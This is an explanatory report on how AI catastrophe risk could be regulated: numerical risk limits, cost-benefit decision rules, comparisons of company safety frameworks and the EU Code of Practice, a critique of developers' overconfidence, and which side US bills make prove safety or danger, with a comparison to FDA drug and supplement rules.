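
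Nobody can follow these steps for AI, because there is no record of catastrophes to start from and no reliable list of ways to cause one. The limits for each developer would also be very strict. Suppose society accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI catastrophe, and regulators divided this equally among five developers and 20 routes to catastrophe. Each developer would have to keep the risk from each route below 1 in a million per year, and no existing method can show that a developer has done so.

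Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in writing limits down. A risk limit doesn't tie developers to safeguards that may soon be outdated, and it makes people act on their risk estimates. But whoever sets the limit must first decide which harms count, what benefits could justify them, and whether the cost of safeguards matters. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for risks to places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Because these decisions depend on values, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to make them.

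*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited, who answered in autumn 2024. Respondents generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. They also thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. Respondents were not asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues warn that the questions may have implied that they are.

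Setting limits on measurable things is more workable. Stelling and colleagues favour linking an indicator of risk to an indicator of how well safeguards work. For example, a policy might require any model that scores above 0.8 on a virology test to have a filter that stops at least 99.9% of a standard set of dangerous requests. Outsiders could check both figures. However, showing that meeting the requirement keeps the risk low enough would still take a risk model.

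### Weighing costs and benefits

Unlike a limit on risk, a comparison of expected costs and benefits accounts for how much good a model might do. Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test" is one example. Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta's policy also assesses benefits as well as risks.

Suppose a company can release a model to everyone, release it only to vetted users, or withhold it. This table gives the result for society in billions of dollars.

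| Choice | If safeguards hold | If safeguards fail | Expected value with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +10 | −1,000 | +9.0 |
| Release to vetted users | +4 | −20 | +4.0 |
| Keep back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three people who accept every number in the table would make different choices if they followed different rules. One who wants the highest expected value would release the model to everyone. One who follows a worst-case rule, and picks the choice whose worst result is least bad, would withhold it. The third follows one of the many versions of the precautionary principle, which is to rule out any choice that could plausibly cost more than $100 billion and then pick the best of the rest. That person would release the model to vetted users.

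Expected value depends on a probability that nobody knows. In the example, only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 164 is the expected value of releasing the model to everyone higher than that of releasing it to vetted users. If estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the rule could support either choice. It also adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them, although the people harmed by a catastrophe may have gained little from the model.

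The worst-case rule ignores probability, so it would require withholding the model even if the chance of failure were one in a trillion. It also helps little when withholding the model could be disastrous too, for instance because the model would have helped to stop an epidemic. The precautionary rule depends on its cut-off and on the meaning of "plausibly". With a cut-off of $10 billion, it would forbid release to vetted users as well.

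Ziosi and colleagues also mention robust decision making, which climate planners use to test each choice against many possible futures. As the chance of failure rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the expected value of releasing the model to everyone falls from $10 billion to slightly below zero. The expected value of releasing it only to vetted users falls from $4.0 billion to $3.8 billion. A cautious company could reasonably accept a smaller possible gain for a result that depends so little on the unknown chance of failure. This is a good argument for releasing risky abilities in stages, though it assumes that the company has thought of the right futures to test.

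### What developers have to show

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could choose what kind of thresholds to use. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies and the EU's Code of Practice differ in what a developer must show and who checks it.

| | What the developer must show | Who decides | Outside check |
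|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Optional |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | There is an adequate safety case for each critical capability the model has reached | A governance body within the company | Optional |
| EU Code of Practice | Each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable by criteria set in advance, with a safety margin | The developer | The EU's AI Office, usually with independent evaluators |

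OpenAI is the most specific about the harm it wants to prevent. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives no probability at which it would consider the risk "sufficiently" minimised. Google DeepMind requires a structured argument, which is easier to examine than a bare conclusion, but its own governance body decides whether the argument is adequate.

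The Code of Practice requires more, because a developer that signs it must send its reasoning to a regulator with legal powers. But the developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It can give its estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so it could comply without giving a probability.

Some American states have given AI developers' safety policies legal force. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety policies and incident reporting. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published policy faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague policies, since a company that says it "may consider" pausing development can hardly violate that commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use such phrases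 for important decisions, and that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that AI companies' safety policies show much more confidence than the evidence supports. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the paper as individuals, not on behalf of their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The three researchers reviewed five policies written between December 2023 and March 2025, some of which the companies have since replaced. None of the five specified how much residual risk the company would accept or included a plan to estimate it.

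Their complaint is partly about wording. They added phrases such as "we believe" to sentences from the policies to show how often companies wrote about test results as if they were facts about the model. For instance, Google DeepMind described its plans for models that "pose risks of severe harm", when it could only mean models it had assessed as posing them. A company that forgets this difference will not plan for a dangerous model that passes its tests.

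Collman and colleagues also found a contradiction in Anthropic's policy. The company promised to make a compelling case that none of the threats it left out posed a substantial risk, yet it left out highly persuasive AI because it did not understand the danger well enough. As the researchers say, a poor understanding of a risk is no reason to think the risk is small.

Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk before and after safeguards, including risks that nobody has thought of, and to stop if the total exceeds the expected benefits. They accept that some figures would be guesses. They think an honest total would be unacceptably high and that companies have a strong incentive not to calculate it.

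Developers can reply that they allow for abilities they have missed, since Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 without proof that it needed to. They can also argue that a published guess would look more reliable than it is. The Reactor Safety Study had far better data, and regulators still had to disown its overall figure. Stelling and colleagues, who criticize the policies, concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that flexible wording may be practical when so much is uncertain.

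This is a fair reason not to let a guess decide whether to release a model, but a weaker one for leaving unknown risks out altogether, because doing so in effect counts them as zero. A company could instead give them a rough range, explain where the range came from and let critics argue about it, as Anthropic did in August 2026 for novel biological weapons.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this uncertain, the decision can depend entirely on who has to prove their case. Suppose the plausible estimates of a risk run from well below the legal limit to well above it. Neither the developer nor the regulator can then prove which side of the limit the risk is on. The model therefore stays off the market if the developer must prove that the risk is below the limit, but can be released if the regulator must prove that it is above.

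Recent proposals in the US Congress assign this burden very differently. Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent organisations would test the models. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards.

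Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would put the burden of proof on the government. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. To do so, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

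Anthropic's trigger sets a numerical limit on severity, but whether it is met depends mostly on how "imminently" the harm would occur. Someone who used a model to design a biological weapon might need months or years to make it. The government might therefore have strong evidence that a model was dangerous and still be unable to show that the harm was imminent. The developer would also hold most of the evidence about the model that the government would need.

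One argument for putting the burden on the government is that officials can misuse a power to block products, and a court hearing would protect a company from an arbitrary ban. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the administration in mind. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, the company said it would revise the wording on overriding state laws.

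Requiring approval has its own problem, since somebody has to decide what proof is enough. If the regulator insists on a tight upper bound on the risk of catastrophe, no developer will get approval. If it accepts a well-argued claim that the risk is low, the law adds a second opinion but no firmer standard. A second opinion could still be valuable if it comes from people with no stake in the release. This is one reason the advocacy groups behind a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), want mandatory independent audits as well as standards that companies don't write.

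American law treats two similar kinds of product in these opposite ways. A company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, which takes years and delays some treatments that patients need. Since 1994, companies have been able to sell most dietary supplements without approval, and the FDA must prove that a supplement is unsafe before banning it. In 1997 the agency proposed restrictions on ephedra, a herbal stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes, but it did not ban the stimulant until 2004. By then it could point to many people who had fallen ill, whereas a regulator trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to make its case before there were any victims.
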